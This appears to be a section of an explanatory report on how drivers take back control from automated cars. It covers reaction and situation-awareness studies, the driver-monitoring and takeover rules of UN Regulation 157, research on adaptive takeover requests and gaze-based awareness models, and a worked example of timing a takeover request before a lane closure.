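The 2.7 s average does not show how long a driver needs. Drivers who are given more time take longer, partly because they check the mirrors and adjust their seat. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and the averages leave out people who never responded. Participants also usually knew a request was coming. An owner who gets one every few months may respond more slowly than a participant on their second takeover of the afternoon. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time limit, because crashes come from the slowest responses.

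A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Drivers with little time to take over tend to brake and steer more abruptly, and takeover time is measured only up to their first input, whether or not that input is sensible.

### How long it takes to rebuild the scene

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested step 3 separately. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 s long, of a three-lane motorway seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars in view. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed.

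Participants stopped getting significantly better at counting the cars after about 7 s and at placing them after about 12 s, but they were still getting better at judging speeds between 12 and 20 s. This makes sense because a person has to find a car before they can watch how it moves. The speed differences were also small, at most 2.5 m/s. Even so, a car 20 m behind in the next lane and closing at 2.5 m/s halves the gap in 4 s, which matters to a driver about to change lanes.

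The test was harder than driving because it counted every car equally, while a driver can often ignore the ones behind, but it was easier in that participants only had to watch. Reacting to one hazard takes far less time. MIT CSAIL's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* reports that people need 390 to 600 ms to detect and react to a hazard after a single glance. A driver who looks up may therefore spot a moose almost at once and still not know whether there is a car in the lane they are about to swerve into.

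Samuel and colleagues (2016) came closer to real driving in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*. They returned control to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 s before a place where a pedestrian might be hidden. Drivers needed at least 8 s to be as good at spotting such hazards as people who had been driving all along.

Asking drivers whether they are ready would not help much. In the motorway test, people who felt they had too little time did no worse, on the whole, than those who felt they had enough. Gaze might be a better guide. Participants split their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors for the first few seconds, then settled on the road. A follow-up by Lu, Happee and de Winter, *Modelling the Dynamics of Driver Situation Awareness in Automated Driving*, presents a model that predicts awareness from the time since the handover, and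 suggests counting the driver's eye fixations per second. Both measures show that the driver has had a chance to take in the scene, but not that they have done so.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving cars that keep their lane without supervision on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires the car to check the driver's state one way before a takeover request and another way after it.

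While the car drives itself, it has to check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two different signs of availability in the last 30 s, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. Without two such signs, the car gives a warning and issues a takeover request no more than 15 s later. This check detects sleep or illness, but somebody engrossed in a film easily passes it.

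After a takeover request, the car switches to testing whether the driver is attentive. It can hand over control when the driver takes hold of the wheel and it confirms that they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or that their head movements are directed at the driving. A driver can meet this condition in about 1.5 s.

The regulation does not require any test of the driver's awareness. A driver who passes both checks may still not know what is in the next lane. The driver can override the system at any time, so the car could not keep control of the steering until it had proof of awareness.

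The driver has at least 10 s to take over. If they don't, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", the regulation's name for the fallback stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, the manoeuvre can begin at once. For events the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the takeover request has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching them.

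In the slowest case these rules allow, a driver falls asleep just after last showing signs of being available. The car can take 30 s to detect this, warn for 15 s and wait 10 s for a takeover. At 30 m/s, it covers 1.65 km in those 55 s before it starts to slow down. That is acceptable only if the car can drive safely in the meantime, so the regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. Neither Ford in the BlueCruise crashes could stop for a stationary vehicle at the speed it was travelling.

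The regulation also requires the car to suspend films and games on its own screens as soon as it issues a takeover request. This doesn't stop the driver from using a handheld phone, the distraction with the clearest effect on takeover time.

### Adapting the request to the driver

The 10 s minimum is the same for a driver already watching the road and one with a laptop open. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), Gomaa, Engel and colleagues looked for ways to adapt the takeover request to the driver's gaze and workload. They ran two simulator studies and proposed rules based on the results, but they did not build or test an adaptive system.

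In one study, 37 people did a visual search or watched for red dots while the car drove. They then had 4, 8 or 12 s to take over, signalled by a sound and a countdown, with no hazard ahead. The last column is the time allowed minus the time left.

| Time allowed | Average time left at takeover | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.3 s | 2.7 s |
| 8 s | 4.6 s | 3.4 s |
| 12 s | 8.3 s | 3.7 s |

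When the countdown was three times as long, drivers spent only one more second preparing to take over. After taking over, they directed about 4% of their fixations at the mirrors, compared with 7% to 8% when they drove the whole way by hand. A longer countdown did not significantly change the share of fixations on the mirrors, or how steadily drivers held their speed or moved the steering wheel.

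Gomaa and colleagues nevertheless recommend 12 s in complex surroundings and 8 s in simple ones. Their study supports this only weakly, though the advice may be good. Drivers felt less rushed with 12 s than with 4 s. Gomaa and colleagues also conclude that longer countdowns improved lane keeping in complex surroundings, but they report no test of this, and on their other measures extra time did not help significantly more in complex surroundings than in simple ones. For a longer countdown to help, the system probably has to stop drivers pressing the button at 3 s or give them a reason to look around first.

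The other study tested where to show the takeover request. Each of 29 drivers got requests 7 s before a hazard, either on the windscreen or on a tablet beside the wheel. They missed 3 of the windscreen requests and 15 of the tablet ones.

The evidence for adapting to a driver's gaze is less clear. Gomaa and colleagues sorted the drivers into two groups by where they looked. In the results section, the group that looked at the road for longer missed 4 requests and the group more absorbed in its tasks missed 14, but the discussion section describes the groups the other way round. Until this contradiction is resolved, the study can't support a rule that treats the two kinds of driver differently.

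In the countdown study, drivers wore a cap of 24 electrodes to measure their workload, but the signal showed no significant difference between any of the conditions. Gomaa and colleagues attribute this to the physical movements of driving, which disturb the recording, and conclude that the method isn't mature enough for cars.

### Comparing what the driver saw with what is there

SituWare, the German research project behind *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tries to estimate which parts of the scene the driver is still unaware of. Its designers applied their software to a takeover at motorway roadworks, where the lane ends and the driver has to change lanes.

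Suppose three cars are in the lane the driver must join: A in front, then B, then C. Since the request, the driver has looked at A through the windscreen and at C in the mirror, but not at B. The software works through the scene like this:

1. It adds A and C to its model of what the driver knows, because the probability that the driver has fixated each of them is above a set threshold. It leaves B out.
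2. While the driver looks elsewhere, it moves A and C forward at constant speed, on the assumption that this is what the driver expects.
3. It works out the gaps. In the driver's version of the scene there is one long gap between A and C. The sensors show two short ones, with B between them.
4. It lists the lane changes that are possible in each version. The driver could reasonably aim for the middle of the long gap, where B is.
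5. It ranks the differences by importance and directs the driver's attention to B.

If the driver hasn't noticed a lorry following in their own lane, a prompt about it can wait, because the lorry doesn't affect any of the available gaps. Basing prompts on whether an unseen vehicle affects those gaps is better than counting glances, because it focuses on what the driver needs to be aware of for the manoeuvre they are about to make.

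The constant-speed assumption resembles the one Biswas and colleagues used for collision warnings. If C speeds up by 5 m/s just after the driver's glance, 4 s later it is 20 m ahead of where the driver expects it to be, so the software can flag C even though the driver has looked at it.

The model probably overestimates what the driver is aware of. After one sufficiently long look at another vehicle, it tracks that vehicle's position and speed using the sensors on the driver's car, whereas people in the motorway test were still getting better at judging speeds after 12 s. It also assumes that drivers are aware of every car they have fixated on, but drivers in Delft failed to recognise many of the road users they had looked at. The software runs in real time with up to 20 other vehicles, but its designers had not yet tested whether the complete system improves takeovers.

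### Working through a 10-second budget

A car is travelling at 30 m/s, and its map shows that its lane closes ahead. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 112 m to stop. To give the driver 10 s to take over before it starts braking, it has to alert them 412 m before the closure. Its designers must also decide what evidence the car should wait for before handing over control.

| The car hands over when | Time after the request | Distance to the closure |
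|---|---|---|
| The driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes on the road | 1.5 s | 367 m |
| The driver has had time to count the cars nearby | 7.5 s | 187 m |
| The driver has had time to place them | 12.5 s | 50 m, already braking |
| The driver has had time to judge their speeds | 20.5 s | 0 m, stationary since 17.5 s |

If the car hands over control at 1.5 s, the driver has plenty of road left but knows almost nothing about the traffic. At 7.5 s the driver knows more, but a gentle lane change, with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², takes about 3.5 s, or 105 m. That leaves 82 m, less than 3 s, to find a gap. If the car waits until the driver is fully aware, it always stops in its lane, with traffic coming up behind it.

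The car can keep driving while it points out what the driver has missed, then hand over at perhaps 5 or 6 s. It can also ask the driver to take over earlier, but a request 20 s before the braking point has to come 712 m from the closure. That is beyond the range of most sensors, so the car relies on a map that may be out of date, and it may interrupt the driver for roadworks that have already ended.

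Let q be the probability that the lane really is closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless request does 2 units of harm and a botched takeover 100, and that the extra 10 s cuts the chance of a botched takeover from 4% to 1%. Asking early is better when

q × 3 > (1 − q) × 2,

or when q is above 0.4. For a driver with a laptop on their knees, the extra time might cut the chance from 11% to 1%, and the threshold falls to about 0.17. If the map gives a 30% chance of a closure, the car should ask the laptop user now and leave the other driver alone until it knows more. As with Yiqi Gao's controller, misjudging the driver changes only the timing, and the car can still make its fallback stop.

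An unexpected obstacle leaves the car little choice about how much warning to give the driver. If a car travelling at 30 m/s first detects a fallen load 250 m ahead, it has to start braking within 4.6 s to stop in time at a deceleration of 4 m/s². It can alert the driver to take over, but it has to plan to stop without help.

### Cars that let the driver look away

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original version was mainly for traffic jams, with a limit of 60 km/h and no lane changes. The current version allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, a car must be able to change lanes during a fallback stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder, because a car stopped in a fast lane is the kind of hazard that the two Fords hit.

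Few models had offered conditional automation by early 2026. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed from 60 to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that works at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it introduced in January 2026. General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028.

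Britain decides separately which cars count as self-driving. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), says that cars approved under Regulation 157 for use on British roads should meet the self-driving threshold, but the agency reviews each approval before adding a car to the official list.
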